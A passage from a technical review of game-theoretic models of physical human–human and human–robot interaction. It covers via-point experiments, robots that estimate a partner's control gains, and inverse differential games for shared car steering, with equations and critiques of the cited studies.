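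The three groups of five pairs differed in the information they received about their partners. The haptic group only felt the spring. The visuo-haptic group also saw an arrow showing the spring's force, and the partner-visible group saw the partner's cursor. Each pair made 12 movements without the spring, then 120 with it, then 24 more without it. The experimenters switched the spring off for occasional trials among the 120.

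The model treats the players as two point masses joined by a spring. Sager, Plate and colleagues (2026), in *CorleoneGame*, a library of games from biology, write its mechanics in continuous time as

mᵢv̇ᵢ = fᵢ + k(pⱼ − pᵢ) − bvᵢ,

where pᵢ and vᵢ are the position and velocity of player i's hand, pⱼ is the partner's position, k is the spring's stiffness and b is the damping. The muscle force fᵢ follows the player's command uᵢ with a short lag. Player i's cost is a weighted sum of five squared quantities: the distance from the target at the end, the speed at the end, the distance from the player's own via-point when crossing it, the distance between the hands, and effort. The via-point is therefore the cost parameter that the partner does not know.

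### Nash play and no-partner play

Chackochan and Sanguineti derived two predictions from this model. In Nash play, each player knows the other's cost and the pair use the equilibrium gains. In no-partner play, each player treats the partner's commands as random noise and solves a single-player problem, which requires knowing only their own cost. They still know about the spring and try to keep its force low.

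In simulated Nash play, the two players' hands follow nearly the same path and cross each via-point at about the same time, with little force in the spring. In no-partner play, each player heads for their own via-point and drags the partner along, so the two take turns leading. Player 1 doesn't try to approach player 2's via-point because it doesn't appear in player 1's cost function.

Nash play is not optimal in general, although Chackochan and Sanguineti call the Nash solution optimal. In the scalar game with q₁ = 5 and q₂ = 8, players who ignored each other would use gains of √5 and √8. Their costs would be about 0.99 and 1.58, both lower than the equilibrium costs of 1 and 2, because neither would leave work to the other. In the via-point task, no-partner play produces larger forces. Nash play in that task is also indistinguishable from full cooperation, so the experiment cannot show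 whether people were trying to reduce their own costs or the pair's.

Chackochan and Sanguineti used a leadership index to tell the two predictions apart. The index is the average power the spring delivers to a player's hand over the 300 milliseconds before the player crosses a via-point. They calculated this power by multiplying the spring's force on the player by the player's velocity in the direction of that force. The index is negative when the player leads by pulling against the spring, and positive when the spring pulls the player along. For example, a player who moves at 10 cm per second directly away from a partner 1 cm behind has an index of −0.15 watts. The difference between the partners' indices is large in no-partner play and close to zero in Nash play.

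### What the pairs did

All 15 pairs settled into stable movements, and they soon returned to their original paths when the spring was gone.

| Measure | Change with practice | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Score | P < 0.0001 | P = 0.0015 |
| Force in the spring | P < 0.0001 | P = 0.014 |
| Player 1's distance from player 2's via-point | P < 0.0001 | P = 0.0067 |
| Player 2's distance from player 1's via-point | P < 0.0001 | P = 0.004 |
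| Leadership difference at player 1's via-point | tested only at the end | not significant |
| Leadership difference at player 2's via-point | tested only at the end | P = 0.016 |

Chackochan and Sanguineti tested the first four measures together, so they required a P value below 0.0125 for each. The P value for the group difference in force is just above this threshold. The P value for the difference in score is below it, but they also state that the groups did not differ in score. The clearest result is that pairs with more information passed closer to each other's via-points.

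The evidence on leadership is weaker. At player 2's via-point, the haptic group showed the alternating pattern of no-partner play, with player 2 leading and player 1 following. The partner-visible group came closest to the Nash prediction. The haptic group differed from each of the other two groups (P = 0.03 and P = 0.01), which did not differ from each other. At player 1's via-point the trend was similar but not significant. With five pairs in each group, one or two unusual pairs could have changed these results. Chackochan and Sanguineti advise caution in generalising from them. Outside researchers can only partly check the model because, as Sager and colleagues point out, the published data contain summary measures for each trial but no trajectories.

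### Learning without knowing the partner's goal

The players did not know each other's cost functions, so they could not have calculated the equilibrium in advance. Chackochan and Sanguineti propose that the players approached it through fictitious play, a learning process in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the partner's past actions.

The scalar game shows how this can work. Suppose each player measures the partner's last gain and responds optimally to it, without using the partner's cost parameter. Player 1's best response to a gain of p₂ is √(p₂² + 5) − p₂, and player 2's best response to p₁ is √(p₁² + 8) − p₁. If they start with the gains they would use alone, 2.24 and 2.83, their gains fall to 0.78 and 1.37 after one round. After five rounds they are 0.99 and 1.96, close to the equilibrium values of 1 and 2.

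In the via-point model, each player estimates the partner's commands with a Kalman filter and, on the next trial, treats the estimated sequence as fixed. When information about the partner is less reliable, the estimate is worse and the simulated players behave more as if they had no partner. The simulations reproduced the ordering of the three groups. However, Chackochan and Sanguineti chose some of the parameters to match the haptic group's data, so the agreement with that group partly results from that choice. Also, because each player responds to a fixed sequence of commands and not to a feedback policy, the process without noise could settle only at an open-loop equilibrium, whereas the benchmark is a feedback equilibrium.

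De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational joint action*, developed this idea into a model that can be fitted to each person's movements over many trials. It treats a player's whole trajectory as one action u and the task as a game with quadratic costs that the pair play repeatedly. Each trial has three steps:

- The player senses the partner's action with some error, giving a measurement y.
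- The player updates the predicted action x̂ to A[x̂ + K(y − x̂)]. The Kalman gain K determines how much the new measurement counts, and the retention rate A determines how much of the estimate carries over to the next trial.
- The player picks an action with probability proportional to e^(−J/λ), where J is the action's expected cost given the prediction. Cheaper actions are more likely, and the "temperature" λ falls over time, so choices become less random.

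De Vicariis and colleagues fitted this model to the 2019 data, and it explained on average 86 per cent of the variation in the players' actions. Sensory noise was the only fitted parameter that differed significantly between the groups, and it was highest in the haptic group. The fit thus recovered the experimental manipulation from the movements alone.

### When there are two equally good paths

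In the 2019 task, one order of crossing the via-points took less effort than the other. De Vicariis and colleagues ran a new experiment with 18 pairs and placed one via-point directly above the other, halfway to the target. The game then had two equilibria with equal costs, one for each order, and the partners had to settle on the same one.

Many pairs failed to coordinate. By the end of training, only 7 of 18 players in the haptic group and 9 of 18 in the visuo-haptic group regularly passed within 2 cm of their partner's via-point, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Some players ignored their partner throughout. Other pairs kept switching the order in which they visited the via-points without ever matching, which can happen when both players respond to their partner's last movement. If each visits their own via-point first, each may switch to the other's order on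 the next trial, and they mismatch again.

In the fitted model, the players who learned had less sensory noise than the others, retained less of their earlier predictions and expected their partner to be less predictable. They therefore gave more weight to what the partner had just done. By contrast, in a simulated stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a less valuable rabbit alone, the model's players reliably chose the stag only if they expected a predictable partner and could sense the partner's actions accurately.

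The model was a worse fit for players who did not learn. De Vicariis and colleagues suggest that these players' movements varied too little from trial to trial to satisfy the persistent excitation condition, which would make their parameter estimates unreliable.

### Taking on some of the partner's cost

More recent experiments confirm that people adapt to a partner they can only feel. *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* (2026) joined the wrists of ten pairs of people who naturally moved at different speeds. With a soft connection, the force between partners was about half what it would have been if each had followed their own plan, and with a stiff connection it was about a tenth. In *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans* (2026), De Vicariis, Ivanova and colleagues gave the partners in 30 pairs different initial paths through the same via-points. All the pairs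 became better coordinated, and when one partner's path was simpler, that partner tended to lead.

Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues (2026), in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, tested which cost function people minimise. Forty-eight pairs moved a cursor that stayed midway between their hands. Each player had a narrow or wide target and could also see their partner's. On some trials, the cursor or the targets suddenly jumped 3 cm sideways, and the robots measured how hard each player pushed to correct for the jump. The main measurement covered 180 to 230 milliseconds after the jump, too early for a deliberate reaction.

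The study compared four LQ models in which player 1 has the cost J₁ + αJ₂, where α is the weight on the partner's cost. One model ignored the partner's control. The other three used Nash equilibria with α equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. A player with a wide target has almost nothing to gain from correcting a sideways jump, so a purely self-interested player should respond the same way whether the partner's target is wide or narrow. In both experiments, people responded more strongly when the partner's target was narrow (P < 0.001), even though they were told that success depended only on their own target.

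The model with α = 0.5 fitted best overall. It also predicts that a player with a narrow target will push less if the partner's target is narrow too, because the partner will share the work. Players' early responses matched this prediction when the cursor jumped (P = 0.002) but not when the targets did (P = 0.274). A reviewer suggested that people might have learned how strongly the cursor responded to their own hand, without modelling the partner. Sullivan and colleagues reply that such learning could explain why people pushed less when the partner shared the work, but not why they corrected errors that mattered only to the partner.

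### What a good fit leaves open

Movements that match a Nash equilibrium do not show how the pair reached it. The two people could have used fictitious play, which requires only predicting the partner's actions, and in some games simple trial and error may be enough. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* attributes such behavior to Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of actions from experience.

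A fit also depends on the assumed costs and beliefs. Suppose an observer measures gains of 1.29 for player 1 and 2 for player 2 in the scalar game. If the observer assumes that both players know the game, the Riccati equation gives q₁ = 1.29² + 2 × 1.29 × 2, or about 6.83. But player 1 would also use a gain of 1.29 if q₁ were 5 and player 1 wrongly believed that q₂ was 5. The observer therefore can't tell from the movements alone whether player 1 is well informed or is misinformed and cares less about the error. Assigning people a target or via-point narrows the possibilities, but they still decide how much effort matters to them and, as Sullivan and colleagues found, may add part of their partner's cost to their own.

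Participants in the 2019 experiment gave no consistent answer when asked afterwards what their partner had been trying to do. This fits the idea that they had learned to predict movements without inferring goals, although people may use knowledge they cannot put into words. Those who saw the partner's cursor might also have guessed that the partner had a via-point. Chackochan and Sanguineti suggest testing whether people can transfer what they learned to other tasks, or pairing them with a virtual partner. Someone who has inferred the partner's goal should be able to predict how the partner will move from a new starting point, whereas someone who has learned only a sequence of movements would have to learn the new ones.

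## A robot arm that estimates its partner's control during reaching

The pairs in the via-point experiment seemed to learn how their partner moved without working out what the partner wanted. Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019), in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, gave a robot the same limited kind of knowledge. The robot holds a handle together with a person, estimates how strongly the person responds to errors, and adjusts its own response as the estimate changes. Most earlier robots used simpler strategies. According to Drnach and Ting's (2019) commentary on the work, *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, some overpowered the person to keep the error small, which could cause injury, while others yielded to every push, which could let the error grow.

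### The handle and the robot's response

The task is to move the handle to a target that both partners know. Solé Ariza (2019), in *Simulation of interactive motor behaviours in game theory framework for upper-limb rehabilitation*, sets out the equations. Along one axis, let e be the handle's distance from the target and v its velocity. Then

ė = v and mv̇ = −dv + uᵣ + uₕ,

where m is the robot's inertia, d its damping, and uᵣ and uₕ the forces from the robot and the human. With ξ = (e, v), this has the standard form ξ̇ = Aξ + B(uᵣ + uₕ). The robot minimises ∫(ξᵀQᵣξ + uᵣ²)dt, and the model assumes that the person minimises ∫(ξᵀQₕξ + uₕ²)dt.

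Suppose the robot has an estimate L̂ₕ of the person's gain. It solves

0 = (A − BL̂ₕ)ᵀP + P(A − BL̂ₕ) − PBBᵀP + Qᵣ

and applies uᵣ = −BᵀPξ. This is the robot's half of the coupled Riccati equations, with the estimated gain standing in for the person's half. The robot can therefore respond optimally without knowing Qₕ. If the person also responds optimally to the robot's gain and both gains settle, the pair are at a feedback Nash equilibrium.

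### Estimating a gain from prediction errors

The method does not need a force sensor. The robot simulates the handle alongside the real one, using the force it expects from the person, ûₕ = −L̂ₕξ:

dξ̂/dt = Aξ̂ + B(uᵣ + ûₕ) − Γξ̃, where ξ̃ = ξ̂ − ξ.

Here ξ̂ is the predicted state, ξ̃ is the prediction error, and the matrix Γ pulls the prediction back towards the measured state. Engineers call such a simulation an observer. A workable rule for updating the gain is

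dL̂ₕ/dt = αBᵀξ̃ξᵀ,

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the handle is to the right of the target and moves left faster than predicted. The person is then pushing harder than the robot assumed, and the rule raises the estimated gain on distance.

Two theses that build on the 2019 controller give its update rule with ξ̃ − ξ in place of ξ̃. Flipse (2021), in *Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams*, simulated that version on a damped mass following a moving target. The estimates did not converge to the true gains, because a term −αBᵀξξᵀ remains even when the estimate is right, the prediction matches the motion and ξ̃ is zero. This term lowers the estimated gain on velocity in proportion to v², so the estimate drifts from the true value whenever the handle moves. Flipse obtained convergence by dropping the extra term and restricting the form of the estimated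 matrices.

The extra term comes from the stability argument. As Flipse reconstructs it, the argument follows the quantity

V = ½ξᵀξ + ½ξ̃ᵀξ̃ + (1/2α)‖L̂ₕ − Lₕ‖²,

which adds up the tracking error, the prediction error and the error in the gain. If V never rises, none of the three can grow without limit. Assume that the person's true gain Lₕ is constant. An error in the estimated gain then affects V through both the real and the predicted motion, and the rule with ξ̃ − ξ cancels both effects, leaving

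dV/dt = ξᵀ(A − BLᵣ − BL̂ₕ)ξ + ξ̃ᵀ(A − Γ)ξ̃,

with Lᵣ for the robot's gain. The designer can make the second term negative by choosing a large enough Γ. Flipse takes the first term to be negative as well, because the equilibrium gains stabilise the handle, but this does not follow. When stiff gains pull the handle from rest, its speed builds up before the distance has shrunk much. The sum of squared distance and squared speed therefore rises for a while even in a stable reach.

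Musić and Hirche (2020), in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, avoid this difficulty by leaving the tracking error out of V. Their proof supports the simpler rule and shows that the predicted motion converges to the real motion. It does not show that the handle reaches the target or that the estimated gains are correct. Correct gains require persistent excitation. The proof also assumes that the person's gain is constant, at least in the long run, but someone still getting used to the robot will keep changing it.

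### A control law without a reason

The robot infers the person's control law, which is how much force they apply for each centimetre of error and for each centimetre per second of speed. It does not infer why they apply that force. A person might have a high gain because they care about accuracy, find the effort easy or expect no help.

The robot also does not infer where the person wants to go, because the model gives both partners the same target. Suppose that in the scalar game a person with a gain of 2 is heading for 0.5, while the robot assumes that both are heading for 0. At x = 1 the person pushes towards the robot's target with a force of 1, which looks like a gain of 1. At x = 0.25 the person pushes away from it with a force of 0.5, which looks like a gain of −2. The robot would therefore interpret the person as helping weakly at first and then opposing it.

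Later controllers try to fill this gap. In *Improving Tracking through Human-Robot Sensory Augmentation* (2020), a Kalman filter first estimates the person's gains, then the trajectory they want to follow. The robot combines that trajectory with its own measurements to locate an uncertain target. The controller in *Flexible assimilation of human's target for versatile human-robot physical interaction* (2020) can either assist a person or compete with them to prevent a collision.

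### Dividing the work

To take on a chosen share of the task, the robot needs to know Qₕ, the weight the person places on the error, as well as the person's gain. Li and colleagues' controller can follow a sharing rule, Qᵣ + Qₕ = C, in which C fixes the total weight the pair place on the error. The robot uses the estimated gain to solve the person's Riccati equation for Qₕ, then sets its own weight, Qᵣ, to C − Qₕ. This calculation makes the informed-peer assumption, because it treats the person as already responding optimally to the robot's actual gain.

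The scalar game shows how different weights affect the equilibrium. The total weight is 13 in each of the first three rows. In the last row, the robot's weight is negative, so it benefits from error and resists the person.

| Robot's weight | Person's weight | Robot's gain | Person's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.35 | 0.74 | 3.09 |
| 13 | 0 | 3.61 | 0.00 | 3.61 |
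| −1 | 8 | −0.17 | 3.00 | 2.83 |

When the person's weight halves, the robot contributes more, so the total gain hardly changes. Two controllers that ignored each other would have a total gain of about 5 in each of the first two rows. Flipse finds a similar difference for a steering wheel, and points out that a drawback of the game solution is that each partner relies on the other. If the person in the first row lets go, the error shrinks at rate 1 instead of 3 until the robot adjusts.

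Solé Ariza describes three uses of these weights in rehabilitation. If C is large enough for the robot to finish the movement alone, the patient can gradually become passive. A smaller C leaves part of the work undone, so the patient has to contribute. A negative weight for the robot makes the patient overcome resistance. Solé Ariza's own tests are simulations of ten movements back and forth between two targets, in which each partner initially assumes that the other's gain is zero.

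Li and colleagues tested the controller in simulation and with people. According to Drnach and Ting, the simulated robot adapted both to a person whose strategy changed slowly, as in recovery, and to one whose strategy varied widely, as it may after an injury. In the experiments, healthy people made reaching movements with the robot. It gave more help when someone was too weak to finish the task, and automatically moved from assisting to competing as the person improved. The experiments support the claim that the robot can adjust its role through physical contact alone, but tests with healthy people cannot show whether this helps patients recover.

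Flipse compared two ways of using the estimate in an experiment where 18 people tracked a moving reference with a motorised steering wheel. A complementary robot reduced its effort as the person's effort increased, while a mirroring robot increased its effort with the person's. Both improved tracking compared with steering alone, and the complementary robot improved it more. But people contributed a smaller share of the control with the complementary robot, according to both the robot's estimate and their own reports. Flipse therefore recommends mirroring when the aim is to keep people engaged as well as to improve performance. While validating the controller, Flipse also found that overestimating the person's gain on velocity could make the controller unstable, and decided to estimate only the gain on position.

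### Following a moving target

Musić and Hirche extend the observer from reaching to tracking. Their model of the person has a feedback gain and a feedforward term, a push that depends on the target's motion, not the current error. The robot's cost function also includes the person's effort. The robot cannot choose how hard the person pushes, but if the person pushes in proportion to the error, the robot can reduce their effort by keeping the error small.

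In simulation, the estimates of all three unknown parameters converged to their true values. The target's path was a sum of sine waves, with enough frequencies to guarantee persistent excitation. Musić and Hirche then had a person use a haptic device to track a target along a line for a minute. They had to cut the learning rate from 10,000 in the simulation to 10 because the update amplified sensor noise. The person tracked the target better with the robot than alone, and the robot's feedback gains settled to constant values.

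They interpret the constant gains as a sign that the partners found an equilibrium, but the evidence is weak, because a person who never adapted to the robot would also produce a constant estimate and so a constant robot gain. Before the experiment, Musić and Hirche had written that it was still unclear whether people play Nash strategies in collaborative tasks, because the cost Li and colleagues assume does not match earlier findings that people minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, when they reach.

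### Deciding who leads

A Nash equilibrium is a questionable goal for an assistive robot. The designer chooses the robot's cost function, so the robot has no interests of its own. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2023), in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, therefore use two models of play and switch between them.

In the cooperative model, the two partners minimise a weighted combination of their costs, with the weights set by a parameter α, so the problem reduces to ordinary single-controller LQ control. In the non-cooperative model, each partner has its own cost, an iterative algorithm finds the Nash equilibrium, and α changes how heavily the costs weight the state. Fuzzy-logic rules, which blend graded conditions instead of using sharp thresholds, set α and so determine which partner leads.

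The scalar game shows how much the choice of model matters. At the Nash equilibrium, the robot (player 1) has a gain of 1 and the person has a gain of 2. In the cooperative solution with equal weights, each has a gain of 2.55. If the robot plays its part of the cooperative solution while the person minimizes only their own cost, the person's gain drops to 1.26. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the person's cost falls from 2 to 1.26 and the robot's rises from 1 to 1.51. If both players were people, the second would be exploiting the first, but unless the person is supposed to be exercising, this may be the help the robot's designer wanted it to give.

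Franceschi and colleagues have in mind a person and a robot carrying large parts together, such as aircraft panels. The person may want to choose the route, for example to avoid an obstacle, but the part may block their view, and the robot has information about its own joint limits and the exact final position. The cooperative model applies while the person leads. The robot takes over to prevent a collision, stay within its workspace or place the part precisely. Throughout, a low-level controller makes the robot arm behave like a mass on a spring with a damper. Many other methods change the spring's stiffness during the task, which Franceschi and colleagues consider complex and sometimes risky. They keep the stiffness fixed and use the game to determine only the forces that act on this simulated system.

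In three sets of experiments, they compared their controller with impedance control, which is the spring-like behaviour alone, and with manual guidance, in which the robot follows the person's hand. Each standard method did well in some tasks and poorly in others, whereas the new controller did well in all of them and generally required less force. The new controller has an advantage over Li and colleagues' robot because it uses knowledge of the trajectory the person wants. It does not yet account for contact between the load and its surroundings.

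Whether people themselves play cooperatively is less clear. In the studies that Franceschi and colleagues review, non-cooperative models usually describe people better than cooperative ones do. In one study, six people shared the steering of a car with an automatic system. But across these studies, the experimenters had either prevented partners from communicating or programmed the machine to play non-cooperatively. Franceschi and colleagues argue that people who can communicate and trust each other have reason to cooperate, and that they adapt to a non-cooperative partner.

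### Planning a second and a half ahead

The controllers of Li and colleagues and of Musić and Hirche use costs with an infinite time horizon. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026) object that people plan movements over a limited time, and that an estimator learning only from responses to errors learns nothing when the pair tracks well.

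Their controller solves a new game at every step, covering only the next 1.5 seconds. It assumes that both partners know the trajectory they should follow over that time. Let ξ now be the deviation from this trajectory. The linearised dynamics are

ξ̇ = Aξ + B(uᵣ + uₕ) + c,

where c contains the torque that the planned movement itself requires, such as the torque to hold up a load. The matrices can change with time. The robot solves the coupled Riccati equations backwards from the end of the 1.5 seconds, along with a second pair of equations for the part of each partner's push that does not depend on the error. The robot applies the first command of the solution and then repeats the calculation. Because of c, the partners have to share a load even when there is no error, and how much of it the person carries is evidence about their cost.

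This controller estimates the person's cost function directly, using what Hafs and colleagues call bi-level optimisation. The unknown parameters are θ₁ and θ₂, the person's weights on position and velocity errors, with the weight on effort fixed at 1. The inner level solves the game for a candidate pair to predict the person's torque over the past quarter of a second. The outer level adjusts the candidate to bring the prediction closer to the measured torque, which the robot calculates from the motion and a model of the wrist. To keep up with a control loop that runs 100 times a second, the search tries at most six candidates per step and starts the next step from the latest estimate. The search is local, and nobody has shown that the problem is convex, so it could miss the best fit.

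Since each prediction comes from a Nash equilibrium, the method also makes the informed-peer assumption.

### Differences between people

Hafs and colleagues tested the controller on 30 young adults, each wearing a robotic exoskeleton on the right wrist. The participants bent their wrists up and down to keep a cursor on a moving curve while the robot carried a one-kilogram load.

The first experiment tested whether the estimates responded to an obvious change in behaviour. Ten participants tracked the curve for a minute and relaxed for a minute, in both orders. The estimate of θ₁ levelled off within about 15 seconds of active tracking and fell close to zero when they relaxed (P < 0.001). The estimate of θ₂ did not differ reliably between the two conditions (P = 0.312), so the later analyses use only θ₁.

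In the second experiment, the other 20 participants alternated between five one-minute trials without assistance and five two-minute trials with it. Assistance reduced the torque they applied, the activity of their wrist muscles and their tracking errors. Differences between people accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in θ₁, and differences between each person's trials accounted for the rest, so someone who worked hard in one trial tended to work hard in the others. With practice, the torques of the person and the robot also became more closely correlated.

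Hafs and colleagues suggest that the estimated cost could serve as a biomarker, a measure of how someone controls their movements, but the evidence for this is incomplete. The trials took place in one session, so they do not show whether a person's estimated cost stays the same from day to day. The analysis used only periods of at least ten seconds in which the estimate was nearly constant, which leaves out much of the variation within a trial. Some of the consistency between a person's trials could also come from measurement error. The robot calculates a person's torque using arm dimensions from standard tables, and if these are wrong for someone, the error repeats in every trial and looks like a personal trait.

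### Turning the assistance up and down

The third experiment varied an assistance parameter λ between 0 and 1. The robot's cost was

½∫[ξᵀQᵣξ + (1.5 − λ)uᵣ² + (0.5 + λ)uₕ²]dt.

At λ = 0 the robot gives its own effort three times the weight of the person's, and at λ = 1 it gives the person's effort three times the weight of its own. The same 20 people completed two trials at each of four values of λ, in random order.

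| Measure | As λ rose from 0 to 1 | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Person's estimated weight on position, θ₁ | fell | < 0.001 |
| Person's torque | fell | < 0.001 |
| Robot's torque | rose | < 0.001 |
| Activity of the muscle that lifts the hand | fell | < 0.001 |
| Position error | no difference between any two values | 0.048 |
| Correlation between the two torques | highest at 0.5 and 0.7 | < 0.001 |

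A therapist could therefore change how hard a person works without much effect on the quality of the movement. People did not start tensing opposing muscles against each other, which would have hidden their effort. Those who contributed more than average at λ = 0 also tended to do so at 0.5 and 0.7, but the ordering disappeared at λ = 1, probably because the robot was doing so much that it left little room for individual differences.

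The fall in θ₁ is harder to explain than the fall in torque. In the model, θ₁ describes what the person wants, and λ appears only in the robot's cost function. If the person's aims were fixed, they would push less as λ rose because the robot was doing more, but a correct estimator would keep returning the same θ₁. So either people cared less about accuracy when they got more help, or errors in the model distorted the estimate of θ₁. The model's predictions of the person's torque were off by about 0.3 newton metres, mostly because they were too low. For comparison, holding the robot and its load level takes about 1.1 newton metres.

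Hafs and colleagues call their results compelling evidence that people control their movements in a "game theory like manner". The experiments show that people adapt to the robot's behaviour, but the study did not compare the game model with a simpler one in which people push only as hard as they need to stay on the curve. It compared the controller with earlier game-based controllers only in simulations. The participants had no known impairments, and each controlled a single joint.

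### If people are not optimal controllers

All these models assume that a person at least approximately minimises a cost. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that people often do not do this under uncertainty. People may misjudge probabilities or fear a loss more than they value an equal gain.

In their pilot study, ten participants each held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target 25 cm ahead. On some trials the robot moved the handle straight towards the target, and on the others it pulled the handle to the left with 80 per cent of the force the participant could hold. A screen showed the probability of a sideways pull, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Before each trial, participants chose either to relax or to push to the right in advance. Some pushed more often when a pull was more likely, while the others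 nearly always pushed, even when a pull was unlikely.

Lin and colleagues describe these choices with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. Let success be worth 1, failure −1, and the effort of pushing cost C. If pushing always leads to success, its advantage over relaxing is

2π(p) − C,

where p is the probability of a pull and π(p) is how likely the pull feels to the participant. The function π(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α) has two parameters to fit for each person, α and β, and equals the true probability when both are 1. A further parameter sets how consistently the person picks the better option.

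The results show that people differ widely, but not that they fail to optimise. Someone who judges every probability correctly, and for whom C is below 0.2, should push even when the chance of a pull is 10 per cent. Participants also had another reason to push, because each block continued until they had made ten successful reaches, so failures meant extra work. The model fits four free parameters per person to choices at only five probabilities, so it can match many patterns, and a good fit is not evidence that anyone distorts probabilities.

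People may be poor optimisers, but this would affect the two methods differently. To estimate the gain, Li and colleagues' observer assumes only that a person's force is roughly proportional to the error. It relies on optimality when it converts the gain into a weight for the sharing rule, whereas Hafs and colleagues rely on it in every prediction they fit. The pilot study poses a more direct problem for the observer. Just before the robot moved, the handle was exactly in line with the target, so a control law based on error would predict no sideways force. But participants who expected a pull were already pushing with more than 10 newtons. No gain can account for that force, because they were responding to what they thought the robot was about to do.

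## Inferring a driver's objective in shared steering

In shared steering, the driver and the automation both apply torque to one wheel, and the automation tries to infer the driver's cost function, which describes how the driver weighs lane position, smoothness and effort. Recovering players' costs from their observed behaviour is called an inverse differential game. The driver's gain describes only how the driver responds to errors alongside one particular partner. If the automation starts to apply more torque, the driver will probably apply less, and the old gain will no longer predict the driver's behaviour. The cost function might still predict it, because a designer can put the new assistance into the model and solve the game again.

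### The car and the wheel

Inferring other drivers' costs in traffic calls for nonlinear games, but a single car that keeps its lane at a constant speed is close to linear. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre, ψ its heading relative to the lane, v its sideways speed relative to its own body, r its rate of turning and U its forward speed. On a straight road and for small angles,

ẏ = v + Uψ and ψ̇ = r.

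The tyres supply the sideways forces that change v and r. Each force is roughly proportional to the angle between the direction in which the tyre points and the direction in which it travels. The front tyres follow the steering wheel, whose angle δ obeys

Jδ̈ = uₕ + uₐ − dδ̇ − cδ,

where J, d and c are the wheel's inertia, damping and stiffness, and uₕ and uₐ are the torques from the human and the automation. With the six states y, ψ, v, r, δ and δ̇ collected in x, the model takes the standard form ẋ = Ax + B(uₕ + uₐ). The matrix A depends on the car's speed and on how well the tyres grip.

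### From motion to gains, and from gains to costs

Inga Charaja's 2020 dissertation, *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*, builds on a 2019 paper with Bischoff, Molloy, Flad and Hohmann. The dissertation solves the inverse problem in two steps.

The first step is to estimate the gains. Given samples of the state and the driver's torque, least squares finds the matrix Kₕ that makes uₕ + Kₕx as small as possible over the whole recording. The same calculation gives the automation's gain Kₐ if it is not already known. The motion has to be persistently exciting, or many gains will fit equally well.

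The second step looks for costs that make these gains an equilibrium. Since both gains are now known, so is the matrix F = A − BKₕ − BKₐ, which describes how the car moves with both players steering. The driver's Riccati equation becomes

PF + FᵀP + KₕᵀRKₕ + Q = 0, with RKₕ = BᵀP.

Here the gains are known, so the equations are linear in the unknowns P, Q and R. When the costs are known and the gains are not, the equations are quadratic in P and hard to solve. This step relies on the informed-peer assumption, as does Li and colleagues' sharing rule.

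A smaller model shows the calculation in full. Suppose that the two players' combined input directly sets the car's sideways acceleration, so that ẏ = w and ẇ = uₕ + uₐ, where w is the sideways speed. Let the driver's gains on y and w be k₁ and k₂, and the automation's be l₁ and l₂. With the weight on the driver's effort fixed at 1, the Riccati equation gives

q₁₁ = k₁² + 2k₁l₁ and q₂₂ = k₂² + 2k₂l₂ − 2k₁

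for the driver's weights on y² and w². Inga Charaja uses the same dynamics as an example, with gains of 0.577 and 1.283 for one player and 0.577 and 0.588 for the other. If the first player is the driver, the formulas return q₁₁ = 1 and q₂₂ = 2, the weights that generated the gains.

Some gains cannot be explained by any plausible objective. If the driver's gains were 2 and 0.5 instead, q₂₂ would be about −3.2, which would mean that the driver prefers to slide sideways. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, by Huang, Zhang and Zhu, derives a necessary and sufficient condition for there to be cost parameters that make a given set of stabilising gains a Nash equilibrium.

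### Many costs for one way of driving

The example has a single answer only because it fixes the weight on effort and leaves out part of Q. Scaling the driver's whole cost function does not change the steering, so most methods fix one weight in advance.

The weight on the product of y and w, q₁₂, is left out. A symmetric Q for two states has three entries, q₁₁, q₁₂ and q₂₂, while a gain for two states and one input has only two. The Riccati equation gives a third condition, but that condition also contains an entry of P that doesn't affect the gain. This entry can be chosen to satisfy the condition for any value of q₁₂.

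The 2019 paper described all the answers at once. Eliminating P from the linear equations leaves

Mᵢθᵢ = 0,

where θᵢ lists player i's unknown weights and the matrix Mᵢ depends only on the dynamics and the observed gains. The solution set is every θᵢ that satisfies this equation and puts a positive penalty on the player's own effort. Each player has a separate equation, so any acceptable cost for the driver can go with any acceptable cost for the automation.

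The number of equations is the number of states times the number of the player's inputs, so the six-state car gives six equations, while a symmetric Q has 21 distinct entries. Inga Charaja shows that symmetric matrices always give more unknowns than equations. If Q is diagonal, the car has six state weights and one effort weight, and the answer is unique up to scale exactly when Mᵢ has rank at least six. Engineers often assume a diagonal Q because the cross terms are hard to interpret, but the uniqueness then depends on an assumption about the driver that is not tested against the data.

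Inga Charaja selects one answer from the set by minimising the squared length of Mᵢθᵢ over positive weights, a quadratic programme that a computer solves quickly. *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (2023) gives other algorithms that return a set of equivalent cost functions, including one that does not need a model of the dynamics, and demonstrates them in simulation. *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, by Molloy, Inga and colleagues, considers players who fix their plans in advance. It gives conditions, similar to persistent excitation, under which the answer is unique, and also tests its methods in simulation.

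Physical constraints can further enlarge the set of objectives that fit the observed behavior. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (Kumar and Reddy, 2026) studies systems in which part of the state responds instantly to the players' inputs, as in a rigid linkage. A penalty on that part of the state then acts like a penalty on effort, so the two can be impossible to tell apart. An observer who leaves the constraint out of the model may also mistake its effects for a player's preferences.

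### When the choice of cost matters

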